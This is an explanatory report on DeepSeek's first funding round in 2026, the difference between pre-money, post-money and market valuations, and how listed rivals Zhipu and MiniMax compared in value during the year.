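# DeepSeek's valuation and the ranking of Chinese AI startups in 2026

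## How AI companies are valued and ranked

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, the kind of AI that writes text and computer code. In mid-June 2026 The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had closed its first round of outside investment at a valuation of more than $50 billion. The Journal called it China's most valuable AI startup, a description that SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) and other outlets repeated.

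DeepSeek's rank depends on what counts as a startup. It led among independent, privately held companies that mainly develop AI models. But Zhipu, a Beijing rival that trades in Hong Kong, had a market value of $95 billion that week, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is also private and has a large AI business alongside its others. Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) put its value at around $600 billion.

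### The four companies

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. At the start of 2026, DeepSeek was private and had never taken outside money. Its main model in mid-2026 was V4, which it released in April.

Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in Beijing in 2023, sells its models under the name Kimi. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has around three trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Moonshot was private by choice at the start of 2026. According to Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), Yang argued in an internal letter on 31 December 2025 that private markets remained more efficient for AI startups.

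Zhipu is the oldest of the four. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and co-founder Liu Debing is its chairman. It develops the GLM models and sells mostly to businesses. It was private until 8 January 2026, when it listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, a name it later changed to Z.AI.

MiniMax listed on the same exchange a day later. Yan Junjie co-founded the company in Shanghai in 2022. Its main model in mid-2026 was M3. Most of its income comes from consumer apps such as Talkie, where users chat with fictional characters, and Hailuo AI, which makes videos.

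Model quality does not determine how AI companies rank by valuation. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 62.1%, MiniMax's M3 59.0% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 55.4%, according to Wallstreetcn's *智谱万亿，该重估MiniMax了*. Yet in the same month DeepSeek was worth more than three times as much as MiniMax.

### What a private valuation measures

A private company has no daily share price, so it gets a value when it sells new shares and agrees with investors on how large a stake their money buys.

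Suppose investors pay $10 million for a tenth of a company. At that price, the whole company is worth $100 million, which is its post-money valuation. Subtracting the new $10 million gives the pre-money valuation of $90 million, which is what the investors agreed the company was worth before their money came in. The founder, staff and earlier backers keep the other nine tenths, and they might not find buyers for all of those shares at the same price.

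The difference between pre-money and post-money valuation matters for any ranking, because a company can raise its post-money figure simply by raising more money. If the investors in the example had put in $30 million at the same pre-money value, the post-money valuation would have been $120 million, even though no one valued the existing business more highly. Jiang's figures for DeepSeek, about 50 billion yuan raised and about 400 billion yuan post-money, imply a pre-money valuation of about 350 billion yuan.

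The price also depends on negotiation among a few parties, who may want more than shares. New investors often get extra rights, such as first claim on the proceeds if the company is later sold at a low price. The headline valuation then applies their share price to every ordinary share, even though ordinary shares lack those rights. Some buyers may also be insiders. The largest investor in DeepSeek's June round was Liang, who already controlled the company. A private valuation is still meaningful because investors paid that price, but they paid it for only part of the company.

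### What a market value measures

The usual measure of a listed company's value is market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the total number of shares, including those that nobody is trading. The shares that people can freely buy and sell are called the free float. HKEX's *Proposals to Optimise IPO Price Discovery and Open Market Requirements* (2025), a rule paper from the operator of the Hong Kong exchange, describes the free float as shares that are held by the public and carry no restriction on disposal.

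A common restriction is a lock-up, a period in which an investor has agreed not to sell. Hong Kong imposes a six-month lock-up on cornerstone investors, who commit before a listing to buy a fixed amount of the shares.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 shares. Its founders, staff and early investors hold 960 and may not sell them yet. The other 40 are the free float. At HK$10 a share, the company's market capitalisation is HK$10,000. If a buyer then pays HK$15 each for two shares, the market capitalisation rises to HK$15,000, although only HK$30 has changed hands. The 960 locked-up shares are now valued 50% higher, though nobody has bid for them. A sale of two shares at HK$7 would lower the market capitalisation just as easily.

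Zhipu's market capitalisation on its first day of trading was calculated the same way. Knowledge Atlas' *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026) records 215.7 million shares listed on the Hong Kong exchange and another 224.5 million, or 51% of the total, not listed on any exchange. China Daily (2026) gave a market capitalisation of about HK$57.9 billion for that day, which is the share price of HK$131.5 multiplied by the listed and unlisted shares together.

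The portion of shares actually available to trade, called the free float, was far smaller. Yu and Vishnoi, in *China's hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July*, cite HSBC estimates from May 2026 that put it at 4% for Zhipu and 5% for MiniMax. Such a small float makes prices volatile and short selling expensive. Short sellers borrow shares they think are overpriced, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. The yearly cost of borrowing had reached about 27% of the shares' value at Zhipu and 39% at MiniMax, compared with 0.25% for an ordinary, easily traded stock. Pessimists mostly had to stay out, so the price reflected the views of the remaining investors.

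When the optical-chip maker Xizhi Tech (2026) listed in Hong Kong in April, it warned investors in a notice that its share price "could move substantially even with a small number of H Shares traded". H shares are the Hong Kong-listed shares of a mainland company.

The end of a lock-up allows investors to sell but does not require them to, so the share price will not necessarily collapse. Zhipu's shares rose 13% after the cornerstone investors' lock-up expired in July, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026), because most of those investors had pledged to keep their holdings. The expiry also means that the free-float estimates from May no longer describe the market after July.

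### Asked for, agreed or traded

News reports tend to use "valued at" for figures of three different kinds.

A valuation sought in talks is an asking price. *China's DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation* (Liu, Yang and Osawa, 2026) reported on 17 April 2026 that DeepSeek was discussing its first outside investment, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Within three weeks the reported figure had doubled to $20 billion (Fortune, 2026), and in late May Caixin reported about 300 billion yuan, or $44 billion. Nobody had bought shares at any of these prices. The increases show how eager investors were, and perhaps how the company's expectations rose in response.

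A valuation agreed in a closed round, such as DeepSeek's June figure, is firmer than an asking price because investors have committed money at that valuation. But it is set at one moment and can quickly become outdated. By 15 July DeepSeek was in new talks, and the $70 billion valuation reported in *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) was again an asking price.

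Anyone can check a company's market price on a given day, but that price may be very different a week later. Zhipu's shares closed at HK$1,097 on 12 June, 45% below their peak two weeks earlier, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). That price valued the company at roughly $62 billion, only slightly more than DeepSeek's post-money valuation of $59.2 billion. Jiang's comparison of the two companies, which was fair for its date, used Zhipu's value three trading days later, when it had risen to $95 billion.

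Some figures fall between these kinds. ByteDance's $600 billion valuation comes from private deals in which existing shareholders sold shares to new investors. The buyers paid at that valuation, but the shares weren't traded on an open market and the company raised no money.

### Why the sources are anonymous

Listed companies must publish their accounts and share counts, so Zhipu's exact number of shares is public. Private companies have no such duty. Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026) makes the same point about OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in the United States, which at the time disclosed only a few measures of their business. Outsiders therefore learn about private funding rounds mostly from people close to the deals, who usually speak anonymously.

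DeepSeek did not respond when AFP asked about the June round, and the reported investors either declined to comment or did not reply, according to AFP's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round*. The Information relied on two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Jiang's more exact figure of 400 billion yuan is compatible with "more than $50 billion", but it came from only one person.

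Such people are often well placed to know, but they may also have something to gain, particularly during talks, when a high figure in the press can attract other bidders or hurry a hesitant one. This is a reason to trust figures for closed rounds more than figures from talks. Repetition in the press adds little support for a figure, because many articles can go back to the same few conversations. Fakti.bg's *DeepSeek is now China's most valuable AI startup* credits the Journal and its sources, and AFP's account relies on the Journal and The Information.

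### Value against revenue

All four companies were losing money or making little profit, so investors looked for another way to value them. By May 2026, Caixin reported, the preferred measure was annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current monthly income from subscriptions and usage multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $10 million last month has an ARR of $120 million, even if it earned almost nothing in the previous eleven months.

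When a company is growing fast, its ARR can far exceed its actual sales. The Information reported in July that DeepSeek's annualised revenue was nearing $500 million. In August it reported that the company's actual revenue for the first seven months of the year was $70.7 million. Both figures can be right only if most of that revenue came near the end of the seven months.

ARR also depends on which period's income is used to estimate a year's. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) gives Zhipu's sales of model access to programmers and businesses an ARR of $1.6 billion based on all of August, and $2 billion based on the latest week. The higher figure assumes that income will stay at the level of one very good week for a full year.

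A company's revenue multiple is its value divided by its yearly revenue. A company worth $100 million with revenue of $2 million has a multiple of 50. The multiple can vary greatly depending on which measure of revenue is used. In May, Yu and Vishnoi put Zhipu and MiniMax at roughly 400 to 600 times sales, while Caixin put them at over 100 times ARR the same month.

Estimates for private companies also vary because outsiders have to guess at the revenue, so a multiple is only useful alongside the revenue figure behind it. In September, the research firm Rhodium Group put DeepSeek at 163 times its ARR, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Huxiu's figure that month was just under 70. At the $74 billion valuation then in circulation, the higher multiple implies an ARR of about $450 million and the lower one more than $1 billion.

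### Yuan, Hong Kong dollars and US dollars

DeepSeek raises money in yuan, Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong dollars, and most rankings use US dollars. This report converts amounts at the exchange rate on the relevant date, and a plain dollar sign means US dollars. The date hardly matters for the Hong Kong dollar, because the city's monetary authority keeps it between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar. The yuan moved more during 2026. Caixin's conversions imply about 7.0 yuan to the dollar in February, Jiang's imply just under 6.8 in June, and those in TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* imply about 6.7 at the end of October. At those rates, 400 billion yuan is worth $57 billion in February and almost $60 billion in October.

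## DeepSeek's first funding round, April to June 2026

Until the spring of 2026, DeepSeek ran on money from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, which trades with computer models. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), High-Flyer chose the name DeepSeek in May 2023 for a new independent organisation that would build large models. Its stated goal was human-level AI, at a time when many startups were changing direction because bigger companies had entered the field.

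Reports differ on who funded DeepSeek before the round. In April 2026 The Information described High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner and funder, but in June it wrote that DeepSeek had relied entirely on Liang's personal wealth. The difference is small in practice because Liang controlled both. He owned about 90% of DeepSeek before the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Harici's *DeepSeek raises $7.4 billion in funding round, surpasses $50 billion valuation*. He held only 1% in his own name until late April.

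### Why Liang took outside money

DeepSeek sought outside investment to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek secures funding for future growth* (2026). Its revenue could not have covered much of either. The Information put revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at roughly ten times the total for 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan. The June round raised about a thousand times that 2025 amount.

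Three people familiar with Liang's thinking gave The Information a second explanation. They said he changed his mind because of Mythos, a model that the US competitor Anthropic previewed in April. Anthropic described the model as able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

The two explanations are compatible, since a stronger rival makes it more expensive to keep up, and most of the expense is chips and people. But the Reuters account is easier to check. The STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial news service, reported in July that DeepSeek's first big step after the round was a hiring drive for work on AI agents, search and computing infrastructure. The Mythos account depends on what other people say about Liang's motives, and its timing is tight. The first report of funding talks came out on 17 April, which would have left Liang at most 17 days to drop a three-year policy and approach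 investors, though that is possible if investors were already waiting.

Liang did not promise investors early profits. A source told Jiang that, at an online meeting in May, Liang told them DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of its models and had no interest in anything else.

### From $10 billion to more than $50 billion

Reports in April initially described DeepSeek raising at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. That would have given investors about 3% of the company. On 22 April, five days after its first report, The Information wrote that DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of more than $20 billion. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and the e-commerce group Alibaba were in talks to invest.

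The amount sought grew even faster than the valuation. By 11 May, DIGITIMES put it at $7 billion in a headline, more than twenty times the amount first reported.

The last part of the rise may only reflect a switch from pre-money to post-money figures. Adding the roughly 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised to Caixin's late-May figure of about 300 billion gives about 351 billion, almost exactly the value implied by a stock-exchange filing in July. If Caixin's figure excludes the new money and the filing's includes it, the price had stopped rising by the end of May.

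These earlier figures all came from talks that were still under way. *DeepSeek Targets $59 Billion in First-Ever Raise* (Tech Times, 7 June 2026) also gives a target from the talks, $59 billion, at a time when Tencent and the battery maker CATL were still weighing their stakes. Reuters reported a valuation of 350 billion to 400 billion yuan after the investment that month.

The Information reported that the round had closed on the evening of 15 June in California (16 June in China), and the Journal followed within a day. Both gave a valuation of more than $50 billion. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. The valuation was the first agreed price in the series. The Information called the deal the biggest first-time fundraising by a Chinese startup.

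### Who put in the money

Liang contributed the most, about 20 billion yuan. The table combines reported contributions with stakes derived from China's business register, where companies must list their shareholders.

| Investor | Contribution (billion yuan) | Stake in DeepSeek from the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | no new shares in the July register entry |
| Tencent | about 10 | about 2.8% |
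| CATL and a related fund | about 5 | about 1.4% |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | about 0.85% |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 | about 0.85% |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | about 0.85% |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 2.9 | 0.83% |
| Shixiang (venture capital) | about 1.5 | about 0.43% |
| Loyal Valley Capital (private equity) | about 1.5 | about 0.43% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (state) | about 0.98 | 0.28% |

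*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) gives the amounts for Liang, Tencent, CATL and the state fund, and Guiji Guancha Pro (2026) gives those for NetEase, JD.com and IDG. Monolith's amount comes from the July filing. The figures for Shixiang and Loyal Valley are estimates based on their shares of the investors' joint vehicle. The amounts add up to 50.9 billion yuan, close to 郑's total of about 51 billion, so the list is probably complete or nearly so.

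The reports largely agree on the contributions. Harici puts the state fund's contribution at about $150 million, or roughly 1 billion yuan. Jiang describes Liang's 20 billion yuan as nearly half of the round, but it was about 39%.

The group of investors changed during the talks. Alibaba, a likely investor in April, does not appear among the shareholders that the STAR Market Daily traced through the register. Jiang noted speculation that the state's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, would lead the round, but a different state fund took part instead and supplied about 2% of the money.

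### How the investors hold their shares

Most of the investors own DeepSeek shares indirectly, through a limited partnership, a firm in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money and share in the gains.

The partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, was set up in mid-May, apparently for this round. The outside investors put their money into it, and it bought new DeepSeek shares. The register entry made public on 15 July lists it as the owner of about 8.52% of DeepSeek. An investor with a tenth of the partnership is therefore entitled to the gains on about 0.85% of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's shareholder list shows only the partnership.

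The investors have no votes in DeepSeek because the general partner controls the partnership's shares. Harici describes the general partner as a senior executive of the startup, while Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that The Information named Liang. Later register data support The Information. A November article by the business news outlet Yicai identifies the general partner as a company called Hangzhou Chengce, and 郑 writes that Liang owns 99% of it.

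The investors also accepted a five-year lock-up, The Decoder reported, which would keep them from selling until mid-2031 if counted from June 2026. DeepSeek began preparing for a stock-market listing in Shanghai within weeks of the round, and it is unclear from the reports how the lock-up would apply once the shares trade.

The state fund got better terms. According to Harici, it invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and may do what it likes with its stake. But it owns only 0.28% of the company, which is too little to decide a vote.

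### What the July filing implies

DeepSeek never announced the round, so the best evidence on the price comes from a luggage maker. Anhui Korrun, a listed Chinese company, had put 40 million yuan into a fund run by Monolith. On 16 July it told its stock exchange that this fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265% in DeepSeek, Reuters reported. Dividing the price by the stake gives the value of the whole company:

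2.9 billion yuan ÷ 0.008265 = 350.9 billion yuan, or about $51.8 billion

Two other purchases point to the same valuation. Jiuan Medical, another listed company, disclosed that its Hong Kong subsidiary had paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies a valuation of about 357 billion yuan, or between 349 billion and 366 billion allowing for rounding of the stake. The state fund paid 980 million yuan for 0.28%, which implies 350 billion.

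Reuters warned that 350.9 billion yuan was not the definitive valuation of the round, because the filings did not specify whether the investors had bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them. The register shows that they bought new shares. DeepSeek's registered capital, the amount that shareholders have formally subscribed, rose from 15 million to 16.4475 million yuan, and a company's registered capital increases when it issues new shares. The added 1.4475 million yuan is 8.8% of the new total, which matches the combined stake of the partnership and the state fund. The 350.9 billion yuan figure is therefore a value after the new shares were issued. Sacra, an investor-research site, also treats it as the post-money valuation.

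On that basis the standard calculation is short:

- Pre-money valuation: 351 billion − 51 billion = 300 billion yuan, or about $44 billion.
- Share sold: 51 billion ÷ 351 billion = 14.5%, or about 14% if the round is taken as 50 billion yuan.

The second result fits the register only if Liang's 20 billion yuan is counted as buying shares at the price the outside investors paid. Those investors put in about 31 billion yuan and received 8.8%, but Liang received no new shares alongside them. He didn't receive any later in the summer either, since registered capital was still about 16.45 million yuan when the second round's investors arrived, according to Yicai.

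In April, however, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang's direct stake rose from 1% to 34%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc*. Liu reports in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* that Liang used his own money. He may have bought the added stake with some or all of the 20 billion, or he may have given DeepSeek the money without taking shares for it. The choice made little difference to him because he already owned about 90% of the company.

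Other reports give different valuations, which can be checked against the filing. The Monolith fund got 0.83% of DeepSeek for 2.9 billion yuan. That investment would have bought 0.73% at the post-money valuation of 400 billion yuan given by Jiang's source, and 0.88% at Yicai's post-money figure of around 330 billion. Guiji Guancha Pro gives a pre-money valuation of 367.5 billion yuan, or more than 418 billion after the new money, which would have made the stake 0.69%.

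This makes about 351 billion yuan the best-supported figure for the June round. Jiang's 400 billion may come from treating 350 billion as the pre-money valuation and adding the 50 billion raised. Yicai's figure is close to 351 billion minus Liang's 20 billion, though that could be a coincidence. The headline of "more than $50 billion" is barely correct at 351 billion yuan.

### Liang's stake and control

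Liang's share of DeepSeek fell from about 90% to about 82%, because the new investors' 8.8% diluted every earlier shareholder in proportion (91.2% of 90% is 82%). After the second round, the technology site IT Home reported that his combined direct and indirect stake was 67.42%. Reversing the dilution from that figure also gives just under 82% for the summer and slightly less than 90% for the spring, assuming that he neither bought nor sold shares in between.

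He still holds about 90% of the votes if he votes the partnership's 8.52% as well as his own shares.

Liang would have kept control of DeepSeek even if he had put no money into the round and outside investors had received ordinary voting rights. Had outsiders supplied all 51 billion yuan at the same price, they would have owned 14.5% of the company and Liang about 77%. Some coverage nevertheless attributes his control to his own contribution, including The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, which calls it a controlling share of the raise that keeps him firmly in charge. The partnership is more useful to him over several rounds, because each sale of shares dilutes his stake but leaves him the votes on the new shares.

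### How much the price shows

The founder, Liang, supplied about 40% of the money, which probably pushed the price up. He owned nearly all of DeepSeek, so a high price favoured him because outsiders got less of the company for their money. His 20 billion yuan also meant that DeepSeek needed less from other investors and could refuse low offers. The cash also added to the company's value. Without it, the same view of the underlying business would have produced a valuation of about 331 billion yuan instead of 351 billion.

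But outside investors as well as Liang set the price. Nine investors or groups of related funds other than him paid about 31 billion yuan ($4.6 billion), and the three purchases that can be checked are consistent with a single price. Several of these investors are large companies that could have declined to invest. The founder's share of the round is a reason to discount its size more than its price, because the $7.4 billion total suggests more outside demand than there was.

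Another reason for caution is that the outsiders bought only 8.8% of DeepSeek. The keenest buyers therefore set the price, as they do for Hong Kong's thinly traded AI shares.

The restrictions on the investors, by contrast, should have made the headline figure understate DeepSeek's value. A share is normally worth less if its owner can't sell it for five years, or if it carries no vote. If the investors paid a price for restricted shares that valued DeepSeek at 351 billion yuan, unrestricted shares should have been worth more.

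Unlike the Monolith fund, the state fund got votes and the freedom to sell. Yet the price it paid implies a valuation of 350 billion yuan, almost the same as the 350.9 billion implied by the Monolith fund's price. Rounding in the state fund's stake could hide a gap of about 2%, but not the large discount that investors would normally get for accepting a five-year lock-up.

Investors may have been so eager to get in that they did not insist on a discount. Giving up their votes made little difference anyway, because Liang could have outvoted them all. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have given the state fund a bargain in return for official goodwill, in which case the price the fund paid is weak evidence of what the restrictions were worth. One small purchase by a government-backed buyer isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

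Foreign investors were largely absent, and all the outside investors in the table are Chinese firms or funds. Semafor, citing Reuters, attributes this to geopolitical constraints that confine DeepSeek's fundraising to China. Fewer potential bidders usually means a lower price, and American and Gulf funds were investing far larger sums in DeepSeek's US rivals.

The counterargument is that DeepSeek had enough bidders without foreign investors. Its reported valuation rose about fivefold in two months on Chinese interest alone. The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026) describes so much money going into Chinese startups that a new one passes $1 billion in value every five days. If many domestic investors were competing for stakes in a handful of leading AI developers, the absence of foreign investors may have made little difference, and domestic investors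 with few other options could even have pushed the price up.

On balance, the June price looks more cautious than inflated. Investors accepted hard terms without an obvious discount, which suggests that demand exceeded the shares on offer. Investors in a second round in October paid much more, valuing DeepSeek at more than $90 billion. The increase is weaker evidence of a cautious June price than it seems, because DeepSeek's sales grew quickly between the rounds and the later investors may have overpaid. But it makes it hard to argue that Liang's money had raised the June price above what anyone else would pay.

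### "China's most valuable AI startup"

*Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) states the Journal's description of DeepSeek as fact. SiliconANGLE and Harici both summarise the Journal's report, but neither names the companies it compared DeepSeek with. Zhipu had a higher market value that week, so the description is true only among private companies.

Jiang was more careful and wrote "one of China's most valuable AI start-ups". He compared DeepSeek with Moonshot, valued at $30 billion, and with the publicly traded MiniMax and Zhipu. DeepSeek led the private companies whichever report of its valuation was right. Even Yicai's low figure of 330 billion yuan, about $49 billion, was more than one and a half times Moonshot's valuation at the time.

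## Zhipu and MiniMax, the two rivals on the stock market

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on consecutive days in January 2026, five months before DeepSeek closed its first funding round. Zhipu's market capitalisation rose from about $7 billion on its first day to almost $170 billion briefly in June, so DeepSeek ranked first only among private companies that month. By early December, Zhipu's value had fallen to about $23 billion. MiniMax's shares also rose sharply in the spring and collapsed in the summer, but from a lower peak.

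### The January listings

Zhipu began trading on 8 January after selling 37.4 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, for a total of HK$4.35 billion. Caixin reported that it raised HK$4.17 billion, which is probably the amount left after costs. The shares closed at HK$131.50, up 13%, valuing the company at HK$57.9 billion, or $7.4 billion.

MiniMax followed a day later at HK$165 a share. Zhang (2026), in *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value as Chinese AI Startup Debuts*, reported that it sold about 29.2 million shares, which comes to HK$4.8 billion, or roughly $620 million. Hong Kong investors applied for more than 1,800 times the shares available to them. The price about doubled on the first day, closing at HK$335 according to Zhang, which valued the company at around HK$105 billion. Once both companies were trading, Xu, in *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions*,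 put MiniMax's value at $14 billion and Zhipu's at about $9 billion.

MiniMax's lead came entirely from the first days of trading. At their offer prices, the two companies were worth about HK$51 billion each. Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Extend Post-Listing Rally in Hong Kong* (2026) cites similar broker estimates of HK$51 billion for Zhipu, from Soochow Securities, and HK$53 billion for MiniMax, from Citic Securities. By the close on 12 January, Zhipu was worth more than HK$90 billion and MiniMax more than HK$120 billion.

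Sales do not explain the gap. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan (about $103 million), compared with $79 million for MiniMax, although MiniMax was growing somewhat faster.

An executive at Fosun Asset Management attributed the demand to how few companies on China's stock markets did only AI, because most work on large models took place inside groups such as Alibaba and Tencent. Someone who buys Alibaba shares for the AI also buys a stake in a large online retailer. This helps explain why both new stocks rose, but not why MiniMax rose more.

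### How Zhipu overtook MiniMax

Zhipu passed MiniMax in market value sometime between mid-January and late May. MiniMax closed at about HK$841 on 29 May, which valued it at HK$264 billion. Zhipu had reached more than three times that value during trading that week. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu Take* (2026), an analysis on an investor website, traces the change in how investors valued Zhipu to a rally after the Chinese New Year holiday in February.

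The most likely reason is that Zhipu's business changed. In the first half of 2025, it earned 85% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, usually as one-off projects. A year later, it earned 86.5% from customers who paid by usage to access its models online, according to Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Revenue from this online business grew 28-fold to 825 million yuan, mainly because of programming. Zhipu also roughly doubled its average price for model access between January and August, while usage rose more than fortyfold.

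MiniMax's equivalent business grew more slowly than Zhipu's, but it still grew eightfold to $73.9 million, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

These results came out in late August, so investors in the spring could see only part of the growth they were betting on. Zhipu's total revenue in the first half was about 22% higher than MiniMax's, yet in late May its shares were worth more than three times as much.

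### Zhipu's share price from January to December

Zhipu's value in the table is its share price multiplied by all its shares, listed and unlisted. The company had 440.2 million shares in January, 445.8 million in June, 465.6 million after it sold new shares in July, and 487.6 million by October.

| Date in 2026 | Share price (HK$) | Market value (HK$ billion) | Market value ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
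| 8 January, close | 131.50 | 58 | 7 |
| 28 or 29 May, during trading | 1,993 | 889 | 113 |
| 12 June, close | 1,097 | 489 | 62 |
| 15 June, close | 1,457 | 650 | 83 |
| 22 June, during trading | 2,980 | 1,329 | 170 |
| 22 June, close | 2,410 | 1,074 | 137 |
| 7 July, close | 1,610 | 718 | 92 |
| 20 July | 890.50 | 415 | 53 |
| 1 September, midday | 1,230 | 573 | 73 |
| 9 October, close | 641.50 | 313 | 40 |
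| 20 November, during trading | 323.60 | 158 | 20 |
| 4 December, close (estimate) | about 362 | 177 | 23 |
| 8 December, during trading | 395.20 | 193 | 25 |

Zhipu's share price reached its first peak at the end of May. Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) dates the peak to 28 May, while a later Caixin article gives 29 May. Two weeks later the price had fallen by 45%.

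Caixin linked that fall to the cornerstone investors' lock-ups, which would end in early July and leave holders with enormous profits free to sell. It also cited Huatai Securities, which pointed to a worldwide fall in technology shares, and SPDB International, which saw money moving into very large new listings. SpaceX went public on 12 June, the day of Zhipu's low close.

Broader explanations account for little of the fall. Zhipu and MiniMax each lost about half their value in two weeks, while the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Hong Kong's large technology companies, lost 8.4% in a month. One explanation specific to the two stocks is that both had lock-ups ending in July. But both also had few tradable shares and very high prices, and either could have caused the same fall even if investors weren't worried about the lock-ups. The evidence for the lock-up explanation is therefore mostly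 timing.

The two companies also joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June, so funds that track the index had to hold their shares. Dolphin Research reports heavy buying on the day the change was announced, before June. Joining the index did not stop the fall in their share prices.

### The June surge

Zhipu's shares rose 32.8% on 15 June, after touching HK$1,620 in the morning. Caixin's *New Model Sends Zhipu AI’s Stock Soaring* (2026) gives two events as background. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2, its most powerful model, to all subscribers of its programming service. At about the same time, Washington had abruptly ordered top US models suspended overseas, which could send foreign customers to Chinese suppliers.

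The timing doesn't show whether the order or the new model raised Zhipu's shares, but a comparison with MiniMax helps. An order against American models should have helped every Chinese developer that sells abroad. MiniMax earns about 60% of its revenue outside mainland China, yet its shares rose only about 7% that day. Most of Zhipu's gain therefore probably came from something specific to Zhipu, and the new model is the obvious candidate. Some of the difference could also come from programmers preferring Zhipu as a replacement for the American models, in which case the order and the new model reinforced each other.

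A week later, Feng (2026) reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* that GLM-5.2 ranked second in the world on Code Arena's list for building the visible parts of websites, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Zhipu's shares rose as much as 42% that day, 22 June, to HK$2,980 before closing at HK$2,410.

Zhipu lost about two thirds of the day's gain within hours, or roughly $32 billion of market value. Some reports confuse the day's high with the closing price. Caixin's *New Model Propels Zhipu AI’s Market Value to Record HK$1 Trillion* (2026) puts the close about 2,400% above the offer price, which fits the day's high. The close was about 1,970% above the offer price.

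### Zhipu's value when DeepSeek's round closed

Zhipu's closing price on 15 June, the last before news of the round, is the one to use in testing the Journal's description of DeepSeek.

The number of shares comes from Zhipu's interim results. They give its share capital on 30 June as 44.584 million yuan, and each share has a nominal value of 0.10 yuan, so there were 445.84 million shares. This is 5.6 million more than in January. The increase equals 15% of the shares sold in the listing, the usual size of an over-allotment option, which lets banks sell extra shares when demand is strong. The calculation is then:

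445.84 million shares × HK$1,457 = HK$649.6 billion, or about $83 billion

Zhipu was worth 60% more than DeepSeek's best-supported June valuation of 351 billion yuan ($51.8 billion), and 40% more than Jiang's higher figure of 400 billion yuan. Two days later, Zhipu's value reached $95 billion. At 351 billion yuan, DeepSeek would have led only if Zhipu's shares had traded below about HK$910. Even on 12 June, after losing almost half their value, they had closed at HK$1,097.

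Zhipu's value, though, came from trading in a small number of shares. A reader could reasonably discount its market price for that reason, but the discount would have to be about 38% to make the companies equal in value.

A share sale in July suggests that such a large discount would have been too harsh at the time. Professional investors paid $4 billion for new Zhipu shares at HK$1,588 each, 9% above the 15 June close. That sum was similar to the outside money in DeepSeek's round. The buyers soon regretted it, but the sale still shows the price Zhipu could get for its shares that summer.

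### The July lock-ups and share sales

The cornerstone investors' lock-up ended on 8 July. Caixin valued the released shares at HK$41.3 billion using the previous day's price, which implies about 25.7 million shares.

Zhipu sold about 43 million shares in its listing, including the over-allotment. If cornerstone investors held 25.7 million of them, only about 17.4 million, or 3.9% of the company, had previously been free to trade. That is close to HSBC's May estimate of 4%. Zhipu's other listed shares belonged to earlier investors, whom Chinese company law bars from selling for a year after a listing. Zhipu's $83 billion valuation at the 15 June close was therefore based on trading in shares worth about $3.2 billion.

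Zhipu's shares rose 13% when the lock-up ended, to about HK$1,820 if they held the gain. Before trading opened the next morning, Zhipu agreed to a placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors. It sold 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588, about 13% below that price, and raised HK$31.4 billion. On 22 June, the day of the record price, shareholders had given the directors permission to issue new shares. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu, described the placement as one of the year's largest share sales in Asia.

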